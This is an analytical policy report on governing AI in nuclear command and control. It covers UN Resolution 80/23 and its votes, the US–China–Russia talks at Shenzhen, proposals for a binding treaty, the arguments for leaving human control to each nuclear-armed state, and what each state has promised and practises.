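States without nuclear weapons, led by Mexico, took the subject to the UN General Assembly in 2025. Mexico submitted a draft resolution on 16 October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, and later sponsors included Bolivia and Brazil, according to the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December as Resolution 80/23.

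In the preamble to the resolution in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the sponsors express concern that AI could weaken human control, distort the setting in which leaders decide and shorten the time for a response, especially at the most sensitive stages, such as the decision to launch. They also list technical faults, including malfunction, intrusion, bias and hallucination (false output presented as fact). They warn that any of these could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. "Unintended" is an important addition because it could cover a launch ordered on a false alarm, which the 1971 agreement probably does not.

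The preamble also quotes the Biden–Xi statement and urges other governments to make similar declarations. It attributes the phrase about "informing and executing" only to France and the United Kingdom, although the United States made the same pledge with them in 2022. The only benefit of AI it mentions is help with nuclear disarmament, for instance with verification.

In paragraph 1, the Assembly "demands" that human control and oversight be maintained over NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons have been eliminated. This is broader than the earlier Biden–Xi statement, which covers one decision, and the 2022 pledge, which covers critical actions, because it applies to the systems themselves, from sensors to launch orders. It also accepts that states may use AI in those systems, so a government could comply while using AI for early warning, provided people kept control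 and oversight.

In paragraph 2, the Assembly urges the nuclear-weapon states to adopt and publish policies stating that people will control and oversee any NC3 system that uses AI, and that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also urges them to put these policies into operation and, if national security allows, voluntarily tell other states how they have done so. This reporting is the closest the resolution comes to verification, but each government would choose what to disclose and there would be no inspections.

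Two phrases in paragraph 2 could cause disputes. If "nuclear-weapon States" has the same meaning as in the NPT, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea could argue that the request is not addressed to them. Paragraph 1 avoids this problem because it names no particular group of states. The sponsors presumably chose the second phrase, "initiate decisions", to rule out a machine deciding on nuclear use by itself. Read literally, though, it might also cover an AI warning system that detects an apparent attack and automatically summons the president to a launch conference, because that would start the process leading to a decision.

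In paragraph 3, the Assembly stressed an urgent need for common understandings, confidence-building measures and "other appropriate measures" to maintain human control and oversight. It left this work to existing disarmament bodies, meetings of treaty parties and regional forums, and did not call for treaty negotiations or create a new group on the subject. In paragraph 4, it put AI in NC3 on the agenda of its next annual session, which opened in September 2026.

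The resolution does not define "control" or "oversight". RSIS, a Singapore think tank, observes that governments still have to settle what each term means and how to hold anyone accountable when the systems are secret. Paragraph 1 is not binding, even if it is called a demand, because the General Assembly can only make recommendations on matters like this.

The vote on 1 December was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as the United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS records that China, India and Pakistan abstained. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states therefore voted against and three abstained.

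These votes do not show that the nuclear-armed states want machines to decide on nuclear use. France and the United Kingdom opposed a resolution that quotes their own policy in its preamble, and joined the United States in explaining that it neglected AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. France and the United Kingdom had no general objection to the UN discussing military AI. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, and neither country voted against it or abstained. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea opposed both resolutions. The broader resolution led to a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026, which *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) described as the first such gathering under UN auspices.

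Observers have given the nuclear resolution a modest welcome. RSIS expects it to put some pressure on governments to behave responsibly, and values the regular discussion it could start. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calls it a cautious step limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The second assessment seems closer to the evidence so far, since none of the governments whose conduct the resolution concerns voted for it.

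There is no confirmed report that the 2026 session has adopted a follow-up. Paragraph 4 guaranteed a place on the agenda but did not oblige any government to submit a new text. Mexico is still promoting the idea. On 3 November its foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said that humans must always take part in decisions to use weapons of mass destruction and that AI must never make them, according to La Razón's *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026). His statement covered only the decision itself, so it was narrower than Mexico's own resolution. The Assembly usually votes on the First Committee's texts in early December, the timing that UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan's Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* gave for a Japanese resolution on nuclear disarmament.

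### From the September announcements to Shenzhen

The most recent talks have been among the largest nuclear powers. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI. If an AI system malfunctioned, one government could use the channel to explain to the other what had happened. Neither measure restricts what AI may do in nuclear command, although the two governments could use either to discuss such a restriction.

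A firmer commitment seemed possible in November, when Xi, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin were due to attend the APEC summit in Shenzhen. On 11 November the *South China Morning Post* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials from the three countries had been negotiating a joint agenda for weeks. The agenda now focused mainly on the role of AI in nuclear command and control, and the war in Ukraine and the denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula had largely dropped off it, according to Fakti.bg's summary of the report, *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*.

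The officials had reportedly discussed several steps. One was to keep final human control over nuclear use, which would have brought Russia into something like the Biden–Xi statement. Another was to prohibit AI-enabled cyberattacks that disrupt nuclear command and communications. This would have been new, since the earlier pledges deal with a state's own use of AI, not attacks on another state's systems. A longer summary by 최 for the South Korean news service Newspim, *미중러, 선전 APEC서 핵무기 AI 통제 논의, 3국 정상회담 의제 조율*, includes both ideas.

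The same summary mentions advance notice of missile launches. China had drawn criticism in July for testing a missile from a nuclear-powered submarine without giving other countries the customary notice. Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought launch notification was the most realistic area for a practical result. Russia already has notification agreements with the United States and China, but those two countries had none with each other.

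RBC-Ukraine's *Україну відсунуть на другий план?* reports that one of the newspaper's sources thought AI would be a relatively easy subject because a commitment would not require a radical policy change. Beijing had offered to discuss nuclear transparency instead of the three-way arms control talks that Washington wanted. Russia was reportedly wary of formal limits on AI in nuclear command.

This account deserves some caution. News outlets in several countries repeated it within a day, but they all relied on one newspaper's anonymous sources. In public, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed only that the three governments were in contact about a meeting, and the Kremlin's spokesman said that a broad range of issues was possible. The governments had not settled the meeting's format. Vedomosti's *Россия, США и Китай ведут переговоры по повестке насчет ИИ* cited a *Wall Street Journal* report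 that Beijing wanted the leaders to read prepared statements, while the Trump administration wanted a freer discussion. The *South China Morning Post* had also predicted a pledge before the 2023 summit, but that pledge came a year later and was narrower than predicted.

The three presidents met on 19 November and issued a four-point declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In the first three points, they committed themselves to UN reform, planned to increase supplies of refined petroleum products, and objected to what they regard as abuses of jurisdiction by the International Criminal Court and similar bodies. In the fourth, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

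The declaration does not mention AI, human control, cyberattacks on nuclear command or launch notification. Of the ideas reported on 11 November, it includes only the statement against nuclear war, which all five NPT nuclear-weapon states had already agreed on in January 2022. The text alone cannot show whether the presidents discussed AI in private or whether their officials tried and failed to agree on a sentence about it.

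The promised dialogue may prove more useful than the rest of point four. China has long refused three-way negotiations on limiting nuclear arms, so its agreement to discuss nuclear risks with both the United States and Russia is a small advance. AI in NC3 would be a natural topic for these talks. But the leaders did not set a date or agenda, or specify which officials would take part. The dialogue also leaves out France and the United Kingdom, which have made the most consistent commitments on human control, and the other four nuclear-armed states. The three governments could work out the missing details at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

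The table below compares the main texts by the stages of a nuclear decision that they cover.

| Instrument | Date | Who accepted it | Stages covered | Legal force | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint pledge at the NPT conference | July 2022 | France, United Kingdom, United States | Informing and executing; deciding by implication | Political commitment | None |
| Political Declaration, final version | November 2023 | More than 50 states, including the same three | None by name | Political commitment | None |
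| REAIM Blueprint for Action | September 2024 | About 60 states, including the same three | Informing and executing; deciding by implication | Political commitment | None |
| Biden–Xi statement | November 2024 | China, United States | Deciding | Political commitment | None |
| Resolution 80/23 | December 2025 | 118 states voted for it, none of them nuclear-armed | Deciding, informing and executing | Recommendation | Voluntary reports |
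| US–China incident channel and AI dialogue | September 2026 | China, United States | None | Political commitment | None |
| Shenzhen declaration | November 2026 | China, Russia, United States | None | Political commitment | None |

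## The case for a binding international rule

A government could abandon any of these commitments without breaking international law, so some campaigners, experts and diplomats want a legal obligation instead. Few of them have said what it should require, and the states behind Resolution 80/23 have not formally asked for one.

The most explicit demand for a binding rule came in July 2026, when the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026) called for a treaty prohibiting the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. It also said that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch. More than 200 people attended the three-day assembly on AI and nuclear war at the Pope's summer residence, including Nobel laureates, nuclear experts and AI specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates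 Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*).

Two other proposals would begin with the nuclear powers. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (February 2025), written with the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, proposes joint declarations by China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (the P5) that would eventually lead to a global agreement. It draws on a dialogue among experts from those countries from 2022 to 2024. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, calls on the major nuclear-armed states to commit formally to human control, "ideally" in a binding agreement.

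Mexico has been more cautious than its allies. In October 2025 its chargé d'affaires at the UN, Alicia Buenrostro Massieu, demanded a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but on nuclear command she asked only that the First Committee address the risks urgently (*Intervención de la Emb. Alicia Buenrostro Massieu*, 2025). When Mexico introduced its draft resolution three weeks later, its delegate assured the committee that the text proposed no new mechanism or process (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). The sponsors' reasoning supports a binding rule better than the resolution itself does. The resolution comes closest to a treaty in its preamble, which recalls that states should consider ways to prevent nuclear war, "where possible through international agreement".

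### The argument

Advocates of a binding rule argue that a nuclear war would harm countries that had no part in it, through fallout, failed harvests and the collapse of trade. In March 2025, according to MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025), the parties to the ban treaty declared that nuclear weapons threaten the security, and ultimately the existence, of all states, whether or not they possess them. Kazakhstan and Kiribati, two of the resolution's six original sponsors, know this from experience, because other countries tested nuclear weapons on their territory. Cameroon told the First Committee that "no algorithm should ever decide the fate of humanity", as quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*. Advocates therefore argue that the nine nuclear-armed governments should not set the rules for a risk that all other countries share.

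A narrower version of this argument applies to countries that rely on a nuclear-armed state to help them if they are attacked. The Observer Research Foundation notes that non-nuclear states see a problem with such assurances, since they cannot check how far a nuclear-armed state has integrated AI into its systems. Both versions give other states good reason to demand a say, but neither shows that a rule written by all states would work better than one negotiated by the nine nuclear-armed states, which alone can carry it out.

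A treaty is also more durable than a pledge, which lasts only as long as each new government agrees with it. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, record that the United States voted for the UN's broader resolution on military AI in 2024 and against it in 2025, after a change of president. In 2025, US diplomats argued that settling the future of AI at the UN would be a "gross violation of national sovereignty". A treaty binds a state until it withdraws, usually after public notice, which is three months for the NPT and twelve for the ban treaty. The 1971 agreement on accidental war has remained in force under ten US presidents. Richard Nixon concluded it without a Senate vote, so a binding rule need not wait for one.

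Governments do leave treaties, however. Bjertén and Varella also describe how Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland began withdrawing from the ban on anti-personnel mines, citing their defence needs, while Ukraine claimed to suspend its obligations during a war. A state that feels threatened might also leave or suspend a rule on nuclear command. But warning and command systems take years to design, buy and test, whereas an army can lay mines within weeks. A rule that held only in peacetime would therefore still shape most of the systems available to a president in a crisis.

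Advocates also want to act before the systems are in place, as governments did in 1995 when they banned blinding laser weapons before any army had come to depend on them. In early 2025 the Future of Life Institute believed that no state was yet using AI in command functions. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, a statement Kimball quoted in his remarks to the Rome assembly, published by the Arms Control Association. The commander was describing the analysis of large data streams, not launch decisions. But once a headquarters has reorganised its staff and procedures around a tool, officials will resist removing it because that looks like giving up a capability.

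The timing argument is strong for machines that decide on nuclear use, because no government openly wants them and a ban would require no government to give them up. It is weaker for early warning. The Observer Research Foundation reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini, of the European Leadership Network, in which US, Chinese and Russian sources all describe AI as useful for detecting threats and supporting commanders. A ban on those uses may already be too late. Negotiators who acted early would also know less about the technology, which is a reason to base the rule on what people must do rather than on particular kinds of software.

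Kimball also argues for negotiating because keeping a human in the loop, though necessary, is not enough. He says states have no agreed definitions and no way to hold each other to account. A government can make a political pledge without defining its terms, but in treaty talks other governments' lawyers would press it to define them.

### What a treaty might contain

The table sets out what each proposal would do. All three are outlines, so some entries are inferences from a sentence or two.

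| Proposal | Parties | Would prohibit | Would permit | Would require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the major nuclear powers (Kimball) | At least the United States, Russia and China | Decisions on nuclear use without effective human control; AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation | AI tools that assist people | Regular reports on AI in nuclear operations; independent audits |
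| P5 declarations leading to a global agreement (Future of Life Institute) | The P5, then other states | "Offensive AI capabilities"; manipulation of data | AI that is transparent, explainable and under human control | Technical meetings, and a meeting of senior leaders at least every two years; national audits and fail-safes, voluntary at first |
| Stand-alone treaty (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly) | Any state | "Reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command; a final launch decision by a machine | Integration that is not reckless | Meaningful human control |

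The state in the earlier worked example could probably keep its warning model under all three proposals. Kimball's proposal would require the state's officials to report the model and submit it to an audit. The Future of Life Institute's principles would be harder to satisfy, because they include explainability, which machine-learning models often lack. Under the Rome proposal, the outcome would depend on whether installing the model counted as reckless.

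Kimball also wants technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak might, for example, stop a planning tool from passing a target list directly to a missile unit. He does not say who would carry out the audits. No nuclear-armed state is likely to let foreigners examine its command software, so the auditors would probably come from another part of the same government. Their audits would help catch mistakes but do little to reassure a rival.

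The Future of Life Institute's plan is easier to start, since declarations need no ratification. The institute concedes that "declarations are not enough", yet nothing in the plan obliges the P5 to negotiate a treaty once they have taken credit for a declaration. The 2022 joint pledge has not led to a binding agreement. Starting with the P5 also leaves out India and Pakistan, whose leaders would have some of the shortest warning times.

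In the Rome proposal, "reckless" could cover any system that lacks thorough testing and human review, or only one that could launch a missile by itself. Mares, in *Nobel laureates call pope's encyclical a 'clarion call'*, described the goal as a treaty banning AI from nuclear launch systems, which goes further than the declaration. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who thinks the declaration's practical value depends on governments turning its principles into rules. Drafters could make Resolution 80/23's demand for human control and oversight a legal duty in the treaty's central article.

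Governments could add a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as they did for blinding lasers. Every nuclear-armed state except North Korea belongs to that convention, but it works by consensus, so each of them could block the text. Mexico led the negotiation of the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which offers another model. The treaty bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, and a separate protocol commits outside powers not to use or threaten to use them against its parties. All five NPT nuclear-weapon states eventually joined that protocol. Non-nuclear states could likewise write a treaty on AI and nuclear command, with a protocol for the nuclear-armed states that contains the duties only they can perform. Such protocols have a mixed record, however. In 2025 Brazil was still asking the nuclear-weapon states to join the remaining protocols for nuclear-weapon-free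 zones in the southern hemisphere and to withdraw reservations that undercut them.

### Would the nuclear-armed states stay out?

The nuclear weapons ban treaty had 75 parties, none of them nuclear-armed, when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). A treaty on AI in nuclear command could also end up with no nuclear-armed members.

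Advocates can answer that the ban treaty requires a state to give up its arsenal, while a treaty on human control would require it to keep doing what it says it already does. The voting figures in Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) offer some support. The General Assembly passed the annual resolution on the ban treaty by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions. It passed Resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Many governments that reject the ban treaty apparently did not want to vote against human control.

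The nuclear-armed states have moved much less. The Observer Research Foundation thinks the major ones opposed even a non-binding resolution because they wanted to avoid future commitments that might constrain them. Eight states even voted against the paragraph that put the subject on the next session's agenda. In October 2026 the United States told the First Committee that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. This objection to the forum would not rule out the United States negotiating an agreement directly with Russia and China.

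A treaty can also influence states that never join it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has 187 signatories but has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Bjertén and Varella still credit it with making nuclear testing taboo, and both countries stopped explosive tests in the 1990s. President Trump's 2025 order to resume testing has strained that taboo. A similar taboo against AI in nuclear command would probably be weaker, because outsiders can detect a nuclear test but not new software.

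Allies could have some influence. If Denmark joined a treaty, for example, it could ask for assurances about how the United States uses data from the early-warning radar in Greenland. But Denmark could not see what happened to the data in Colorado, and it might not want a dispute with the United States.

These replies justify continued pressure from non-nuclear states, but they don't show that a treaty would control nuclear command if the nuclear-armed states didn't join. A binding rule would need at least the United States, Russia and China, so Kimball's proposal is the most useful of the three if those governments can be persuaded.

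### Would a rule legitimise nuclear weapons?

People who want to abolish nuclear weapons worry instead that if a treaty described how to command them safely, governments could cite their compliance as proof that the weapons were in good hands. At the ban treaty's review conference, Melissa Parke, who directs the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, rejected the idea that anyone can manage nuclear arsenals responsibly. Her reported comment would apply to such a treaty, although it was not about AI.

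This worry has some historical basis. Critics have long complained that the five nuclear-weapon states treat their recognition in the NPT as permission to keep their arsenals, and a framework that began with the same five countries could strengthen that impression. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere ended much of the fallout that had alarmed the public, but the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom kept testing underground until the early 1990s.

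Yet disarmament advocates have mostly supported rules on AI. All six original sponsors of Resolution 80/23 belong to the ban treaty. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme, attacked nuclear deterrence and welcomed Mexico's draft in the same editorial. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that participants at the treaty's review conference raised AI in nuclear command as a new risk. In Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026), International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which helped initiate the Rome assembly, presented the outcome mainly as a call for abolition.

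The sponsors anticipated the objection that a rule on human control could legitimize nuclear weapons. In Resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly affirmed that reducing nuclear risks is "not a substitute for nuclear disarmament", and it limited each demand for human control to the period before nuclear weapons are eliminated entirely. The Rome signatories paired their treaty with negotiations to eliminate nuclear weapons within an agreed time. A treaty could go further and state that nothing in it makes possessing or using nuclear weapons lawful.

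Such a clause should deal with the legal side of the objection. A government could still boast about its safeguards, but nuclear-armed states already call themselves responsible, and a treaty with reports and audits would at least give critics a way to test that claim. The more serious danger is that a narrow agreement takes attention away from alert levels. The Rome signatories also want states to lengthen decision time and move away from launch on warning. If negotiators secured only the rule on AI, a president could still have about seven minutes to decide, and the treaty would certify that a human was in control.

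## The case for leaving human control to each nuclear-armed state

The governments that would have to carry out a treaty mostly say they don't need one, because they already keep people in control of their nuclear weapons. Supporters of this view can regard AI as a serious danger in nuclear command and still expect a government whose survival is at stake to manage that danger better than nearly 200 states could through negotiation.

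### How governments explained their votes

None of the nuclear-armed states that explained their votes on Resolution 80/23 claimed a right to let machines decide on nuclear use. On 31 October 2025, France spoke for itself, the United Kingdom and the United States. In three sentences on the resolution in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), the three governments said they could not support it, thought it did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and reiterated their joint 2022 pledge.

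They did not name a particular benefit or a sentence in the resolution that would have denied them one. One possible reason, which they did not give, is that paragraph 1 covers whole NC3 systems, while their own pledge covers only actions they consider critical. The explanation is still useful evidence of US policy because the Trump administration repeated the "informing and executing" wording in it, nine months after taking office. The better-known US complaint, that the UN was heading towards "a global governance regime" for AI, was about the broader resolution on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association.

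According to UN Transcripts, Russia's delegate called the draft premature because states had not agreed on what AI or human control meant, so any commitment would be speculative and open to conflicting interpretations. The delegate also objected to separating nuclear AI from the wider military balance, and said that such sensitive discussions should take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons.

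The complaint about definitions is fair, but Russia also wants each state to choose its own form of human control. Three days earlier, Vorontsov (2025) had said in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* that "direct control should not be the only option". He was discussing AI weapons in general, and he supported work on a common definition of the technology. Together, though, the two positions would let Moscow reject almost any rule as too vague if it left human control undefined, or too intrusive if it included a definition.

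India (2025) abstained, although it said that its decisions on nuclear use "would be taken by humans". It thought AI might improve NC3, wanted more discussion of concepts that states interpret differently, and objected to stigmatising a whole technology. Pakistan, Israel and North Korea explained other votes on 30 October but did not mention this one.

Several states without nuclear weapons shared the concern about benefits, so it was not just an excuse made up by the nuclear powers. Australia voted for the resolution but wanted more balance. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records that Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text could have explained how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. It also thought one preambular paragraph confused general computer faults with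 those specific to AI, and might overstate how directly an AI error could cause a nuclear incident.

Egypt had the opposite complaint. It supported the resolution but regretted that the sponsors had greatly weakened their original proposal to win agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it.

### Why national policy might be enough

Self-interest gives a government good reason to keep human control of its nuclear weapons, whether or not a treaty requires it. A launch that nobody ordered could lead to the destruction of the country that made it, and a leader who let a machine decide would give up enormous personal power.

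In 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered electronic locks for US nuclear weapons in Europe, although no treaty required them. A Pentagon official described the idea in a public speech that December, apparently in part so that the Soviet Union would hear about it and consider doing the same. Advocates of national control could similarly hope that if one government develops a good safeguard for AI, others will copy it for their own protection.

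The locks also show that the people who operate the weapons may not share a leader's interest in control. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote that the Air Force had set the unlocking codes for Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 so that a code would never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, a president could have relied on a safeguard that the Air Force had made meaningless. An officer under pressure to respond faster might likewise reduce a required human check on an AI system to a formality.

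A second argument is that nuclear forces differ too much for one rule to suit them all. Lin argues this in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, writing that the risks of AI in command depend on a country's forces, doctrine and warning systems. A mistaken warning from AI software is most dangerous in a country that might launch before the attacking warheads land, and less so in one that keeps its missiles on submarines and plans to wait until after they land. A common rule strict enough for the first country might burden the second for little gain.

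This is a good reason for states to use different procedures, but a weaker reason to have no common rule. Governments could agree on a result, such as having a person independently check any warning of attack, and let each state decide how to achieve it.

#### The benefits claimed for AI

AI could help resolve conflicting early-warning signals. If a satellite reports a launch and a radar does not, software might identify the likely cause sooner and give a president more time to think. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) writes that existing US warning systems are already semi-automated and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information.

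Cyber defence may be a more immediate use for AI, since an intruder who altered warning data or blocked an order could cause a disaster without touching a weapon. Lin thinks that, besides predictive maintenance, AI could help restrict access to nuclear weapons and so strengthen human control. For example, it might recognise that someone entering a storage site is unauthorised.

No nuclear-armed state has published results showing how well machine learning performs these tasks in a working NC3 system, so estimates of the benefits are largely predictions. The case for using it in early warning is less certain than the case for using it in maintenance. In 1979, a training tape was loaded into a US warning computer, and Lin thinks an AI given only sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken it for a real attack. A realistic tape contains the data a real attack would produce, so recognising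 the error required information from outside the sensors.

#### Secrecy and the danger of a bad rule

Governments also have reason to fear that complying with an outside rule might reveal sensitive details. A report detailed enough to reassure a rival would probably have to specify which assessments people check, what information they use and how long the check takes. An attacker could use these details to decide where to insert false data or to estimate how long a headquarters would be unable to respond.

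This concern applies much more strongly to a treaty with inspections than to Resolution 80/23, which asks only for voluntary reports that respect national security. Britain, France and the US did not cite secrecy in their explanation for opposing the resolution.

A poorly drafted rule might also prevent improvements in safety. If it required a person to approve every output of an AI system, it could prevent the use of a filter that removes false radar returns. A ban on all AI in nuclear command would be absurd because, as Lin notes, staff almost certainly write reports with software that suggests the next word. These are reasons to draft a rule carefully, but the resolution bans neither use, and the three treaty outlines discussed above would all leave room for AI that assists people.

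#### Limits a state could set for itself

Lin proposes that states limit their own use of AI according to risk. An application is safer if a mistake would have small consequences, people have time to review the output, and engineers can measure whether it works. It also helps if companies are developing similar tools for commercial use, and if operators can isolate the system when it fails and limit the damage.

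Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out does well on most of Lin's criteria. Airlines and manufacturers want the same kind of tool, and technicians can inspect the part before replacing it and check the predictions against maintenance records over time. A model used to inform a president whether an attack is under way does badly, because its mistakes could be catastrophic and people would have little time to review its output and no real attack to test it against. A government that applied these criteria would use AI widely in maintenance and very cautiously in early warning.

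A nuclear-armed state could adopt its own criteria for new systems at once, without waiting for rivals to agree or trusting them to comply. This is probably the best practical argument for national policy. The weakness of such a policy is that the officials who want a new system may also decide whether it meets the criteria, and they may never publish their decision.

### What each state has promised

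The United States has the most detailed policy. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits to keeping a human in the loop, and Congress included a provision on AI in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Under that provision, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including checks that an order is authentic and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

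The provision is a statement of policy that sets no penalty and does not cut off money for a system that violates it. It deals mainly with the weapons and the execution of orders, so it protects less than the posture review does against a warning model that misleads the president. A 2023 bill from Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others would have gone further by denying federal funds to any autonomous system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not enact it.

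The United Kingdom promises to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", whatever use it makes of AI in its strategic systems. Lin sees a gap in such commitments, because a leader could keep political control while relying entirely on automated warning and advice. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to seek an international prohibition on AI in NC3. The government responded by restating its policy of human political control and did not take up the proposal.

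France relies on its joint commitment with the United States and the United Kingdom. That commitment addresses unreliable warnings better than the British phrase does, because it covers the actions that inform a decision.

China's public position comes mainly from its account of the 2024 meeting between Biden and Xi, which says that humans, "instead of AI", should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China also has a long-standing policy of not using nuclear weapons first. If it follows that policy, it has less reason to rush a decision. Neither the account nor the policy covers early warning.

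Russia's published nuclear deterrence policy, revised in November 2024, gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under the policy, reliable information about a ballistic missile attack could lead to nuclear use, so the quality of early warning is particularly important. The policy does not deal with AI. Vorontsov, speaking about AI weapons in general, called human control an important limitation.

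Of the other four nuclear-armed states, India has stated its position most clearly. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds that Resolution 80/23 and India's 2026 statement to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, share the conviction that human judgment must remain at the core of nuclear decisions. Pakistan has called for human control over autonomous weapons but is not known to have a detailed policy on AI in nuclear command. Israel has no policy on this that outsiders can assess.

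North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify that a computer would carry out the strike, and it seems more likely that officers with standing orders would. Either way, the official policy is to launch without a fresh decision by the leader, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that every leader's instincts favour control.

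### What is known about practice

There is little public evidence about the systems themselves, and almost none for most countries. The table separates what officials or reliable observers have documented from what analysts infer.

| State | Documented | Inferred | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Semi-automated warning; AI for data analysis at Strategic Command; work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity | AI in systems meant to predict or prevent enemy launches | How much AI-generated analysis reaches nuclear briefings |
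| Russia | Perimeter, which a commander said was on duty in 2011 | Officers still take the final step | Perimeter's present design; any machine learning in NC3 |
| China | New missile silos; Russian help with early warning | A move towards launch on warning; interest in AI for warning | Whether any AI is in service in NC3 |
| France and United Kingdom | Public commitments to human control | Little beyond general military interest in AI | Which AI tools, if any, support nuclear command |
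| India and Pakistan | India sees possible benefits for NC3 | Some interest in AI for warning and analysis | Whether either uses it |
| Israel | Nothing specific | Nothing reliable | Almost everything |
| North Korea | A law providing for an automatic strike | Standing orders to officers rather than a computer | How the order would reach the forces |

#### The United States

Much of US modernisation replaces old equipment. The Air Force stopped using eight-inch floppy disks in one of its nuclear command systems only in 2019. It is now buying new warning satellites and aircraft that can serve as airborne command posts. Newer digital equipment will make it easier to add AI later, but buying it does not mean AI will assess attacks or transmit launch orders.

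General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would help people make decisions but must never make them. In March 2026 the command described AI as integral to its mission, which is consistent with Cotton's position because the command was referring to data analysis. The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, June 2026) that integrating AI into nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, including on NC3 cybersecurity, but the department was concentrating on intelligence, planning, conventional operations and office work. It had also used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran.

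The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* gives a more alarming account. It uses government documents, contract records and commanders' statements to argue that the AI used to find targets in Iran is now coming to nuclear operations. Its main concern is "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an enemy missile before it leaves the ground. AI could help predict that an adversary is about to fire and identify equipment to disable beforehand.

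Contracts and speeches can show that the military wants such tools, but they are weaker evidence that a tool already influences nuclear decisions, since the same software could serve conventional missile defence. Still, if the article is right about the direction, it shows a limit of national promises. The US commitment covers decisions to use US nuclear weapons. It would not stop a US commander from using AI to plan a conventional or cyber attack on Russian or Chinese missiles, and fear of such an attack might lead Moscow or Beijing to make its own decisions faster.

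#### Russia and Perimeter

The best-known example of automation in nuclear command is Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after an attack had killed the leadership. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers, especially Valery Yarynich, and from researchers who interviewed them after the Cold War.

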